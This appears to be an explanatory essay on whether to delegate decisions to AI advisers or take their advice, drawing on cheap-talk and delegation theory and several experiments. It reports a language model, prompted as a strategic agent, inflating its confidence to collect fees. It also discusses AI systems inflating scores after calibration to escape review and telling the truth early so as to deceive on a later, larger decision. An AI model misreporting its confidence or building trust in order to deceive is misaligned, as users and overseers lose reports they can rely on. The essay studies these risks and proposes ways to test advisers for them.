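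Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the problem by checking the text of the messages. They then decoded single figures, ranges and interval labels separately, which raised the score to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also corrected a second error, in a formula that could never return more than two intervals. A third method converted messages into the numerical summaries of meaning that language software often uses. It could not recover the value of a number, and it made nearly complete revelation look like noise.

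The main finding does not depend on the faulty step, since anyone can compare a stated figure with the state plus the bias. But these errors matter when an AI adviser is scored automatically, because a low score may mean that the adviser is concealing something or that the software has misread its messages. An evaluator can tell which only by reading the raw messages.

### What correcting a known offset is worth

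Suppose the city's adviser behaves like these models and always reports the correct sum plus 10 million. The city subtracts 10 million and spends the correct amount, so its loss is zero. If it delegates to the same adviser, the loss is 100. This reverses the ranking from the equilibrium analysis, in which delegation was better than any credible advice.

A real bias is unlikely to be constant. Suppose it averages 10 million and varies around that average with a standard deviation of 5 million, and the variation is unrelated to the correct sum. The city still subtracts 10 million from every report. Only the variation remains, so the loss is 5² = 25. If the city delegates, it bears both the average bias and the variation, so its loss is 10² + 5² = 125.

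If the bias has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the loss is σ² with corrected advice and μ² + σ² with delegation. Correction therefore reduces the loss by μ², however much the bias varies. If the city's estimate of the average bias is wrong by *e*, the loss from advice becomes σ² + *e*², so correcting the advice is better than delegating as long as the error is smaller than the average bias. In the example, subtracting any amount between 0 and 20 million is better than delegating.

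The city can estimate the offset from past decisions for which it later learned the correct sum. With *n* independent cases, the expected loss is σ²(1 + 1/*n*), which is 30 after five cases and about 26 after twenty. This correction needs little data because the city is estimating only one number.

One of the calculation's two assumptions that may not hold is that the adviser would be as biased when acting as when reporting, but the language-model experiment measured only reports. A system that exaggerates in conversation but spends the correct sum when it has control would be a good candidate for delegation.

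The other assumption is that the adviser does not react to the correction. A strategic adviser would add another 10 million to cancel it, returning the city's loss to 100, the same as under delegation. A model that answers a single prompt has no opportunity to learn that its listener is discounting its estimate. A system might learn this if its developer keeps retraining it on users' decisions, and the simulations by Calvano and colleagues show how reward can produce such inflation without any instruction to exaggerate.

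### When the adviser gains from being used

In the flood example, the adviser prefers a different sum for each state, which gives it some reason to distinguish the states in its report. An AI system whose provider earns money when people use it might instead favour the same decision every time. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this case. For each task in a series, an AI agent reports how confident it is of succeeding, and the user then either delegates the task or does it herself. The agent earns a fee whenever she delegates, whether or not it succeeds.

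In the experiment, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. Doing it herself always succeeds but costs 0.50 in effort, and delegating costs a fee of 0.10. She should therefore delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 60 percent. The agent succeeds on 85 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones. Only the agent knows which kind of task it has, and it can report either "high" or "low" confidence. The user does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often its tasks are easy. If she does the task herself, she does not find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

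If the principal expected every agent to be honest, she would take a report of high confidence to mean that the task was easy. Easy tasks sometimes fail, so she would attribute a failure to bad luck. An agent with a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Because the agent would lose nothing by lying, honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in either round of the two-round game.

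Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a strategic agent of high ability and asked it to maximise its total payoff over two rounds. They also gave it the true chance of success on the current task, so it could not be overconfident by mistake. Across about 4,000 trials, which varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the current round, the model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks and 98 percent of the easy ones.

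The model inflated its reported confidence less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium is to report high confidence on every task, it did so on about 72 percent of the hard ones. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's poor forecast of the user's behaviour. The payoffs the model stated implied a 68 percent chance that the user would delegate after a high report, when she was certain to. If they are right, a model that predicted its users better might inflate more.

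They then calculated that a user who takes these reports at face value would lose, on average across the situations in the experiment, 68 percent of what she would have gained from delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the agent reported and how common honest agents were, she could recover only 29 percent of that loss. The other 71 percent comes from information that the reports no longer carry.

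A one-round calculation shows where the loss comes from. It assumes that every agent reports high confidence on 98.3 percent of easy tasks and 56 percent of hard ones. The table gives the user's average gain per task, compared with doing every task herself.

| Share of tasks that are easy | Gain with honest reports | Gain if she believes the inflated reports | Gain if she knows how the agent inflates |
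|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 50% | 0.125 | −0.003 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.050 | −0.152 | 0 |

When half the tasks are easy, a high report means a 59.6 percent chance of success, just under the 60 percent a user needs to justify delegating. A user who understands this does all the work herself, avoiding a small loss but getting none of the benefit of honest reports. When only a fifth of the tasks are easy, knowing that the reports are inflated protects her from a serious loss but still doesn't help her pick out the easy tasks.

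### Offsets and merged reports

A constant offset does no lasting harm because different states still produce different reports. If the adviser adds 10 million to every figure, a correct sum of 40 million becomes 50 million and 41 million becomes 51 million, so the city can reverse the change. An agent that reports high confidence on both easy and hard tasks, however, gives the same report in two different states. The user can lower her estimate of what "high" means, but she still cannot tell whether her task is easy or hard.

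The same problem arises at the end of a scale. If the adviser adds 10 million but never reports more than 100 million, every correct sum above 90 million produces a report of 100 million. The city's best response is to spend 95 million in all those cases. Its average loss is only about 0.8 because few states are affected. The loss would be much greater if most states were close to the ceiling.

Confidence scores are often close to the maximum. In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b real multiple-choice mathematics questions, first outside the game and then within it, and let it report any confidence from 0 to 1. Over most of that range the model could have raised its confidence by a constant amount, but 56 percent of its reports in the game were exactly 1. Outside the game, the model was on average 28.5 percentage points more confident when it was right than when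 it was wrong. In the game, the difference was 13.9 points. When it reported a confidence of 0.9 or more, it was right 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent of the time within it. Some of that fall came from a drop of about six points in the model's overall accuracy, which the researchers could not explain.

So the limit of two reports does not fully explain the loss of information. The agent's incentives probably matter too, because it earns the same fee from every task and has little reason to help the user tell the tasks apart. But the two studies used different models, prompts and payoffs, so comparing them cannot show which difference was responsible.

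Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user has already said, could distort advice in either way. Neither experiment tested it, because the decision-maker never offered an opinion about the answer. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work that links such behaviour to training on human feedback. Suppose the city mentions that it expects to spend 60 million, and the adviser moves its figure halfway towards that. A correct sum of 40 million becomes 50 million, and a correct sum of 80 million becomes 70 million. A city that knew the rule could reverse it by doubling the report's distance from 60 million, but this would also double any other error in the report. If the adviser always agreed that 60 million was right, no correction would help. An offset measured on neutral questions would be misleading in both cases, so it is safer to ask for the adviser's figure before giving one's own.

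### Testing an adviser before relying on it

In both language-model studies, the model was told what it stood to gain. In the first, the prompt gave the bias as a number that the model could add to the state, which is probably a large part of why the offset was almost perfectly regular. A deployed adviser isn't given such a number. Any bias it has comes from its training or its provider's instructions, and may vary with the subject and the wording of the question. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much the bias varies in practice, which determines how good corrected advice can be.

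In the second study, the prompt assigned the model a strategic role and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The 56 percent figure therefore measures how one model behaved in that role, not how often AI systems in ordinary use claim confidence they lack. The result also depends on the prompt's wording. Under other versions, the same model reported high confidence on up to 86 percent of the hard tasks, and a trusting user's loss rose from 68 percent of the gains to as much as 85 percent. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could exploit this sensitivity through instructions that the user never sees.

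To correct an adviser's figures, a user needs a set of cases with known answers from the setting where she will use the advice. The average error is the amount to subtract. She should also plot the correct answers against the reports, because the adviser may exaggerate more at one end of the range than at the other. How widely the errors scatter after the correction matters too, because subtracting a constant cannot separate very different cases that produce the same report. For confidence scores, she can compare the average score on right answers with the average on wrong ones. Scores that are too high by the same amount on both can still be useful, but if the two averages are equal, the score gives her little help in choosing what to delegate.

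Ordinary use provides only some of this evidence. A user who delegates only when the system reports a high figure never learns what would have happened when it reported a low one, so she needs to delegate some of those tasks too, preferably where a failure would do little harm. She should repeat the test when the provider updates the model or changes its instructions. If she is choosing between advice and delegation, she should run the same cases both ways and compare the corrected figures with what the system does when it has control.

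## Allowing for what the decision-maker knows

So far the adviser has known everything relevant to the decision, and the city has known only the range of possible sums. In practice, people who consult AI systems often know something that the system doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a physician who has observed the patient during a consultation and an AI system that compares the patient with similar past cases. If she asks the system for advice, she can combine it with what she observed, but if she delegates the diagnosis, her observations have no effect on it.

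### A local factor in the flood example

Suppose the correct sum now has two parts. The adviser knows the first part, which lies between 0 and 100 million as before. Only the city knows the second part, a local factor such as an unannounced plan to build a school near the river or to move a hospital away from it. This factor can be positive or negative, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ million, and is unrelated to the first part.

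An adviser with full authority now spends β million too much and misses the local factor, so the average loss is β² + τ². The loss from advice does not change. The adviser still tells the city which interval contains the first part, and the city takes the midpoint and adds the local factor, which it knows exactly. The adviser has no new reason to exaggerate, because the local factor changes the sums that the adviser and the city prefer by the same amount. With a bias of 10, the loss from advice is therefore still 308. Delegation is better only if 100 + τ² is less than 308, so τ must be below about 14.4 million.

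| Bias β (millions) | Loss from equilibrium advice | Delegation is better if τ is below (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 159 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 308 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 608 | 14.4 |
| 28 | 833 | 7.0 |

The limit is never higher than 14.4 million, whatever the bias. It is lowest when the bias is either very small or close to 28.9, the point at which the city would do better alone anyway. When the bias is very small, the city loses little by either delegating or asking for advice, so a modest amount of local knowledge is enough to make advice the better choice. This qualifies Dessein's conclusion that a small bias favours delegation. With a bias of 1, the city should keep the decision if its own knowledge varies even a fifth as much as the adviser's.

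*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) describes a 2005 model by Harris and Raviv in which the two sides' information adds up in this way. It also cites a 2013 result by Moreno de Barreda that when a decision-maker has her own rough evidence about the quantity the adviser knows, the adviser reveals less as that evidence becomes more precise. So the sum β² + τ² applies only where the city's knowledge concerns something separate from the adviser's, and a city with its own survey of the riverbanks would need a different calculation.

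If the adviser reports the correct figure plus a constant, as the language models in the earlier experiment did, the city can subtract the constant and add the local factor. Its loss is then zero if it asks for advice and 100 + τ² if it delegates.

### Telling the adviser what one knows

The city could also describe the local factor to the adviser before delegating. If the description is complete and the adviser uses it, the loss from delegation falls to β². If the description is incomplete, the loss also includes the variance of the part left out. With a bias of 10 and a local factor whose standard deviation is 20 million, the loss from delegation is 500 when the city describes none of the factor. To bring that below the loss of 308 from advice, the city must provide information that accounts for about half of the factor's variance.

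The city also has a reason to distort this description, because it could cancel the adviser's bias and get exactly the right spending by understating the local factor by 10 million. But an adviser that foresaw this would add the 10 million back, and the city's briefing would become cheap talk too.

Even when both sides want the same thing, some knowledge is hard to put into words. Economists call it soft information, and an investor's attitude to risk is a common example. Huang and Ouyang, in *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, a presentation to a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, model an investor who may be suited either to shares or to bonds. There is a best action for each type, and the AI adviser knows both. But neither side is sure which type she is. She puts the probability that she is suited to shares at *p*, and the AI puts it at *q*. The AI recommends a blend of the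 two actions weighted by *q*, and she has to work back from it to the blend she would have chosen herself. The loss that remains, which Huang and Ouyang call the debiasing cost, is

(*p* − *q*)² ÷ (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²),

on a scale where each best action has a variance of 1. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5, the cost is 0.18. Without any recommendation, the corresponding loss would be 0.68, so even a recommendation based on a poor idea of her preferences helps a good deal.

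This loss arises because the AI combines two facts into one recommendation. An investor could avoid it by asking for the best action for each type separately and weighting the answers herself. Likewise, a city that cannot explain its local factor can ask the adviser for a figure that leaves the factor out.

Conversation can narrow the gap between *p* and *q*, since both the investor and the AI learn about her from her answers. In the model, clear prompts make up for the AI's poor memory. A better memory can do harm if the two start from different estimates. Suppose she starts at 80 percent and the AI at 50, and the conversation brings her down to 50. An AI that retained nothing would still be at 50 percent and so agree with her, but one that retained every answer would have moved to 20 percent.

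Huang and Ouyang simulated such conversations for 500 investor profiles from a US household survey and measured accuracy against an 11-question questionnaire from the fund manager Vanguard. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 85.4 percent during the conversation, before the adviser had recommended anything, and the recommendation raised it only to 87.0. Final accuracy was 83.5 percent when the adviser saw just the last question and answer, 88.3 when it saw the whole conversation and 89.8 when it saw the completed questionnaire. This suggests that conversation can convey most of what a questionnaire would. But GPT-5 played both the adviser and the investor, so the simulation provides little evidence about how well real people can describe preferences they have never had to explain.

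Some field evidence suggests that soft information is a reason for a person to keep the decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) examined a small-business lender whose loan officers decide on applications after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit over what the recommendations alone would have earned when they collected and used more soft information. They added less when they were tired or averse to algorithms, or when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

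### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

A city choosing a sum of money can reduce the figure its adviser recommends. Many decisions have only two options, such as whether to approve a loan or whether to merge a change into a program. Garfagnini and colleagues find that the comparison between advice and delegation changes in these cases.

Suppose the city must accept or reject a flood barrier. A good barrier is worth 1 to the city, a bad one is worth −2, and rejection is worth 0. The adviser knows the probability that the barrier is good, and the city considers every probability from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If the city knew the probability too, it would accept at 67 percent or more. The adviser gets an extra benefit of 1 from a good barrier, so it favours accepting at 50 percent or more.

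The adviser accepts every barrier with at least a 50 percent chance of being good if the city delegates, and recommends the same barriers if the city asks for advice. These barriers have a 75 percent chance of being good on average, so the city gains by following the recommendation, even though it would reject some of them if it knew more. Its average gain is 0.125 under either arrangement. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that advice and delegation always lead to the same outcome when the decision-maker has no information of her own and the bias is small enough for her to follow the advice. In the example, the bias is small enough if the adviser's extra benefit is at most 3. Above that, the city does better to ignore the adviser and reject every barrier.

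The two arrangements differ once the city has its own evidence. The table applies the equations of Garfagnini and colleagues to a case where the city's evidence is as informative as the adviser's and the errors in the two are independent.

| Arrangement | City's average gain |
|---|---|
| The adviser always decides | 0.125 |
| The city decides on its own evidence | 0.167 |
| The city accepts only if both approve | 0.209 |
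| The city delegates when its own evidence is inconclusive | 0.218 |
| The city hears "yes" or "no", then decides | 0.218 |
| The city hears "yes", "perhaps" or "no", then decides | 0.220 |

Delegating every time is the worst of these because it ignores the city's evidence. The city does much better if it delegates only the inconclusive cases. It rejects the barrier on its own if its evidence puts the chance that the barrier is good below 54 percent, and accepts it on its own if that chance is above 93 percent. In between, the adviser decides, knowing that the city's evidence must have been fairly encouraging. This gives the same result as a simple yes or no from the adviser.

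Advice does better still when the adviser can send a third message, a lukewarm recommendation, which the city can accept when its own evidence is strong and reject otherwise. The improvement is only 0.002, so an organisation might reasonably prefer whichever arrangement is easier to run. Requiring both sides to approve a proposal does less well, because an adviser that expects the city to check will approve weaker proposals.

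### When a better-informed adviser makes delegation worse

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows that delegation does not always become more attractive as the adviser learns more. In the paper, the decision-maker has an algorithm's prediction and may delegate to a human expert with private information, but the reasoning also applies when the expert is an AI system.

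With the same barrier and adviser, both sides now start from a 40 percent chance that the barrier is good. If the adviser's investigation can move that chance only to 35 or 45 percent, the adviser always rejects the barrier, and delegating does no harm. A better investigation might move it to 20 or 60 percent with equal probability. At 60 percent the adviser accepts, although the city would not, and the city loses 0.2, so its average gain from delegating falls from zero to −0.1. An even better investigation, which leads to either 0 or 80 percent, raises the average gain to 0.2, because the city agrees with the adviser in both cases.

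Xu proves that delegation is strictly worthwhile only if the adviser's information can lead to either action and the decision-maker would have chosen the same action each time had she seen that information. If she can choose in each case whether to delegate, a better-informed adviser never makes her worse off, because she can still decide for herself. But an organisation that must always delegate to its AI system may get worse decisions after replacing it with a more capable one that has the same bias.

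### Dividing cases between people and an AI system

An organisation that makes many similar decisions can delegate some of them and keep the rest. According to Xu, the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, automatically accepts for investigation any report whose algorithmic risk score exceeds a threshold. A social worker decides the other cases after seeing the score.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) developed a method for setting such a threshold and tested it on fact-checking. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements rated at 70 percent were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

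In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have achieved by copying the AI. But their performance relative to the AI varied with the probability it gave. When the AI gave 50 percent, they were right 62 percent of the time, while following it would have been no better than chance. When it gave less than 33 percent or more than 69 percent, they did worse than if they had followed it.

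These results implied that the best policy was to let the AI classify the cases it was confident about and to give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. The researchers then compared this policy with several others, using 80,000 judgements from new participants.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without the prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide every case with the prediction | 72.3% |
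| The AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the prediction | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the prediction | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's prediction helped people when they had to decide every case. Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its prediction for the others added only 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. An uncertain prediction contains little information, so people lose little by not seeing it. Dividing the cases also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

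Automating the confident cases improves accuracy only because people make mistakes in using the AI's prediction. A person who weighed her own evidence and the AI's correctly could never do worse, on average, than the AI alone, so handing over cases would save time but not improve accuracy. The participants gave the prediction too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own evidence. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and that correcting the participants' underuse of the AI's information would add only 0.1.

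Professionals may make a different mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own information. Their performance did improve when they had information about the patient's context, which the AI lacked. The fact-checkers were members of the public judging statements from Wikipedia, and had no comparable knowledge. The finding that people and AI gain little from working on the same case may therefore not extend to a decision-maker who knows a great deal that the system doesn't.

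The best division of cases also changes as AI systems improve. The August 2026 version of the fact-checking study estimates what would happen if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The share of cases left to people would fall from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the advantage of dividing cases over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every case after seeing the AI's prediction, they would be right 83.0 percent of the time, compared with 86.4 percent for the AI alone. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o's. When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent mistakes, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

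### What the division assumes about confidence

Under this policy, the AI system gets authority over the cases it is confident about, so the division works only if the system does not misrepresent its confidence. GPT-4o had no obvious incentive to exaggerate. The researchers asked it whether a statement was true or false and calculated its confidence score from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. A system whose provider earns a fee for every automated case might report inflated confidence, as the strategic agent in the earlier delegation experiment did.

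Calibrating the scores against known answers can correct uniform exaggeration, but it cannot separate easy cases from hard ones that receive the same score. A system that starts inflating its scores after the organisation has calibrated them is more dangerous, because it then receives cases that should have gone to people, and nobody looks at them. Having people check a random sample of the automated cases would expose the change.

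An AI system can be right in 95 percent of the cases it rates at 95 percent confidence and still lack the local facts that would show which cases it gets wrong. If the decision-maker often knows such facts, she should be able to withdraw a case before the system decides it.

### How authority affects effort

How much the decision-maker knows depends partly on how hard she, or the employee who decides for her, tries to find out. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an organisation that can give the final say to an employee or to an AI system. The AI has a fixed probability of finding the best project for the organisation, while the employee's probability of finding his own favourite depends on his effort. Whichever of them has the final say adopts the other's proposal if its own search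 finds nothing.

Suppose the AI succeeds 60 percent of the time and the employee's favourite is worth 90 percent of the best project to the organisation. The AI's choice is worth only half as much to him as his favourite. With the simplest cost of effort that Athey and colleagues use, he succeeds with probability 0.7 if he has the final say and 0.4 if the AI has it, because in that case the AI's choice often makes his work irrelevant. As a share of the best project's value, the organisation expects:

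- 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 if the employee has authority;
- 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.74 if the AI has authority.

If he worked equally hard under both arrangements, giving the AI authority would be better, at about 0.85, but the drop in effort reverses the ranking. Athey and colleagues describe such an employee as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel", and show that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI because people investigate more when they can't count on it. This argument weakens as the AI improves. Once the AI succeeds more than 90 percent of the time in this example, it should have authority however hard the employee would otherwise work.

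In the fact-checking experiment, people tried only slightly less when they had help. They consulted outside sources on 63 percent of statements when they saw the AI's prediction and on 69 percent when they did not. The quality of their own evidence hardly changed overall, though it fell somewhat on statements that the AI confidently rated as false. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI predictions reduced effort by nearly 40 percent. The participants in the fact-checking experiment also had the final say on every statement and typically finished in under an hour. An employee who works for years alongside a system that can overrule him may lose much more of the habit of investigating.

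## How the stakes change the choice

Whether the cautious rule of delegating small decisions and keeping important ones is good advice depends on what makes a decision important. The rule has no basis if the only difference is that all the payoffs are larger. If the decision-maker is more uncertain about the important decisions, it can be better to delegate those and keep the small ones.

If the adviser is strategic and has a bias of 10, the city loses 833 by deciding alone, 308 by taking advice and 100 by delegating. If every unit of loss matters ten times as much, perhaps because ten times as many people live by the river, the losses become about 8,330, 3,080 and 1,000. Delegation is still the best choice, though the city has more reason to choose carefully. The advice doesn't change either, because the adviser reports "high" whenever it prefers spending 65 million to spending 15 million,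 and multiplying its losses by ten doesn't change that preference.

Higher stakes therefore affect the choice only if some part of the comparison fails to grow in proportion with the rest.

### More uncertainty with the same bias

Suppose the adviser has a bias of 35. The city can't believe anything the adviser says, and it loses 1,225 if it delegates and 833 if it decides alone, so it should decide alone. But if the correct sum could lie anywhere between 0 and 200 million, deciding alone means spending 100 million and losing 3,333 on average. Delegating still loses 1,225, because the adviser still overspends by 35 million. Advice now helps, because the adviser can credibly report whether the correct sum is above or below 30 million, but the loss formula for such intervals still gives an average loss of about 2,058. The city should therefore delegate.

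For a range of *L* million, delegation is better than deciding alone when the bias β is below *L*/√12, or about 0.29*L*. With a bias of 35, delegation is better only if the range is wider than about 121 million.

This holds only if the bias stays fixed as the range grows. If the bias doubled to 70 million on the wider range, every loss would be four times as large and the city should still decide alone. An adviser that earns a percentage of the spending might well favour larger excesses on larger projects.

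Delegation becomes less attractive when only the city can resolve the uncertainty, as with the local factor. If the adviser's reports are off by a fairly constant amount, the city can correct them however wide the range is. Extra uncertainty then makes deciding alone worse without making delegation any better than corrected advice.

### A fixed cost of review

Taking advice uses somebody's time, and that time may cost the same whether the decision is large or small. Let *A* be the loss from advice, *D* the loss from delegation, *F* the cost of the review and *s* the value of avoiding one unit of loss. Advice costs *sA* + *F* in total and delegation costs *sD*. If *A* is smaller than *D*, advice is better when

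*s* > *F*/(*D* − *A*).

When the city can correct the adviser's average bias, *D* − *A* is the square of that bias, so the condition means that a review is worthwhile if an error as large as the average bias would cost more than the review. If checking takes ten minutes of a person's time, worth perhaps $10, she should delegate any decision where an error of that size would cost less than $10. An error of 10 million in flood spending would cost far more than a review.

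This supports the cautious rule only where review improves the decision. When a strategic adviser has a constant bias of 10, delegation gives a smaller loss than advice, and raising the stakes increases the difference. In the fact-checking experiment, people who reviewed every prediction also did slightly worse than the AI alone. If each error had been a hundred times as harmful, their review would have done a hundred times as much harm.

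People may look harder when more depends on the answer, so *A* falls as *s* rises and the case for review gets stronger. Review may also take more effort, since a large contract takes longer to read than a small one. If that effort grows in proportion to the stakes, it no longer gives any reason to treat large decisions differently from small ones. Some of the work can be shared across many decisions. A company that spends a week measuring a system's average error can use the result every time it consults the system, so the measurement may be worthwhile even if each decision is minor.

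### A severe worst case

The calculations so far assume that the decision-maker knows how the system is biased. She may instead think it is probably aligned with her aims but might be seriously misaligned. Let *g* be what she gains by delegating to an aligned system instead of deciding herself, and Λ what she loses by delegating to a misaligned one. If α is the probability that the system is aligned, delegation is worthwhile on average when α*g* is larger than (1 − α)Λ, which means

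α > Λ/(*g* + Λ).

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, she needs to think the AI is more likely than not to be aligned. If the loss Λ is 10 times the gain *g*, she needs a probability above 0.91, and if it is 100 times *g*, above 0.99. Only the ratio matters, so multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change the threshold. A decision becomes more dangerous to delegate when the possible loss grows by a larger factor than the possible gain.

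In the flood example, an aligned system might still have a bias of 10, in which case delegating to it would reduce the city's average loss by 733 compared with deciding alone. A misaligned system might spend either nothing or 100 million, whichever is further from the correct sum. Its average loss would be about 5,833, which is 5,000 worse than deciding alone, so delegating is worthwhile only if the probability that the system is aligned is above 0.87. If the range is 0 to 200 million, the threshold is 0.86, because the wider range raises both the possible gain and the possible loss. The squared error understates the danger here, since a city with no defences could lose far more than money.

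High thresholds are hard to apply. When Λ is 100 times *g*, delegating at a probability of 0.98 loses about *g* on average, while delegating at 0.995 gains about half of *g*. A user is unlikely ever to have evidence precise enough to tell those two probabilities apart. Decision rules that guard directly against the worst case do not require an estimate of this probability, but they give up some gains.

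The threshold also depends on which decisions the principal hands over. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove, under some assumptions about the available choices, that a principal who would trust an agent with any problem needs nearly perfect alignment. If she learned exactly what the agent believed and valued, she would have to agree with its preferences between any two acts. But delegating only problems of a particular kind can be rational even with considerable misalignment, provided the agent's better information makes up for it.

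A single high-stakes task can greatly raise the probability of alignment needed to justify delegation. Suppose a company gives a system 100 tasks. An aligned system would gain the company *g* on each task, while a misaligned one would lose it *g* on 99 of them and 1,000*g* on the last. The average loss from a misaligned system is about 11*g* per task, so delegating the whole set requires an alignment probability of about 0.92. Without the last task, a probability just above 0.5 is enough.

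Herrmann and colleagues point out that a capable agent has options its principal lacks, so it encounters different problems from the ones she would have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. This makes *g* and Λ harder to estimate. A user who calculates the threshold from her own past decisions may miss the decisions that create the greatest risk, because she never had to make them.

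### When lying costs the adviser something

Raising the stakes can also change what the adviser reports. In Crawford and Sobel's model, lying does not in itself make the adviser worse off. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, assumes that it does, and more so for bigger lies. The reason could be audits that punish false reports, the work of falsifying records, or an aversion to lying, which some experiments have found in people.

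In the version that Kartik works out in full, the adviser names a figure and incurs a penalty of *k* times the square of that figure's distance from the truth. The adviser still exaggerates. The city expects this and reduces whatever it hears, so an adviser that told the truth would lead the city to spend too little. When the correct sum is low enough, each sum produces a different report, so the city can work out the correct sum exactly. The exaggeration starts at zero and rises towards β/*k* million as the correct sum increases. But figures above 100 million have no meaning in this example, so the adviser claims the maximum for every correct sum above some point.

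With a bias of 10 and *k* equal to 1, that point is about 86 million. The city learns any sum below that point exactly and loses 2 on average, compared with 100 under delegation.

If the adviser's payoff from the decision becomes four times as large while the cost of a given lie stays the same, the effect is the same as cutting *k* to a quarter. The table applies Kartik's equations to the flood example, with *k* equal to 1 in the first row. Delegation costs 100 in every row.

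| Adviser's payoff from the decision | What the city learns (millions) | Loss from advice |
|---|---|---|
| As at the start | the exact sum up to 86, otherwise only 86–100 | 2 |
| 4 times as large | the exact sum up to 62, otherwise only 62–100 | 45 |
| 10 times as large | the exact sum up to 32, otherwise 32–46 or 46–100 | 132 |
| 150 times as large | only 0–30 or 30–100 | 308 |

In the last row the cost of lying is too small to have any effect, so the city gets only the two intervals of ordinary cheap talk. The best choice changes from advice to delegation somewhere between the second and third rows. Delegation becomes the better choice even though the adviser has more reason to lie, because it loses the same 100 whatever the adviser would have said, and the bias in this example is small and known. With a bias of 35, weaker advice would instead make deciding alone more attractive to the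 city.

Kartik proves that advice is better than delegation for every bias once *k* is high enough, and finds numerically that a value of ¼ is enough. When the bias is small and *k* is ¼, the vague interval at the top of a range scaled to 1 is about 4*b* long, so the loss from advice is (4*b*)³/12. This is less than the loss from delegation, *b*², whenever *b* is below 3/16. Dessein's finding that small biases favour delegation therefore depends on the penalty for lying being small.

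An organisation can stop the advice from deteriorating by raising the penalty for lying as the stakes rise. A penalty proportional to the size of the project would keep *k* constant, unlike a flat fine. It is less clear how this applies to an AI system, because training a model to be honest may deter lying as a penalty does, but nothing guarantees that the deterrent grows with what the model stands to gain. An aversion to lying that grew with the harm to the listener would, unlike a fixed one, make advice more reliable on the decisions that matter most to her.

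### A good record on small decisions

An adviser may also tell the truth now so that people will believe it later. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a decision-maker who is unsure of her adviser's motives and can judge them only by its actions. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. As Morris (1997) describes the model, an adviser with bad motives sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit that reputation.

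A case with two decisions shows how the stakes affect the timing. Suppose that in each decision a user gains the stakes if she follows true advice, loses the same amount if she follows false advice, and gets nothing if she ignores the advice. An aligned adviser always tells the truth. A misaligned adviser has aims exactly opposed to hers and gains whatever she loses. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that her adviser is aligned, and after each decision she learns whether the advice was true.

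If the misaligned adviser lies on the first decision, it gains the first stakes, but the person it advises ignores it afterwards. If it tells the truth, it loses the first stakes by helping her, but can then gain the second stakes by deceiving her. The adviser therefore does better by telling the truth first and lying second if the second stakes are more than twice the first.

The user then learns nothing from her first experience, because both kinds of adviser would have behaved the same way. She should still put the chance of alignment at 80 percent. If the second decision were less than twice as important as the first, a misaligned adviser would lie at once, so a truthful first report would prove that the adviser was aligned.

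The adviser's record can also be partly informative. Suppose she starts with only a 30 percent chance that the adviser is aligned, and the second decision is more than twice as important as the first. She will then follow the adviser's second report only if the first raised her confidence. In equilibrium, a misaligned adviser tells the truth on the first decision three times in seven. A truthful first report therefore raises her estimate of the chance of alignment from 30 to 50 percent, just enough for her to be willing to follow the next one.

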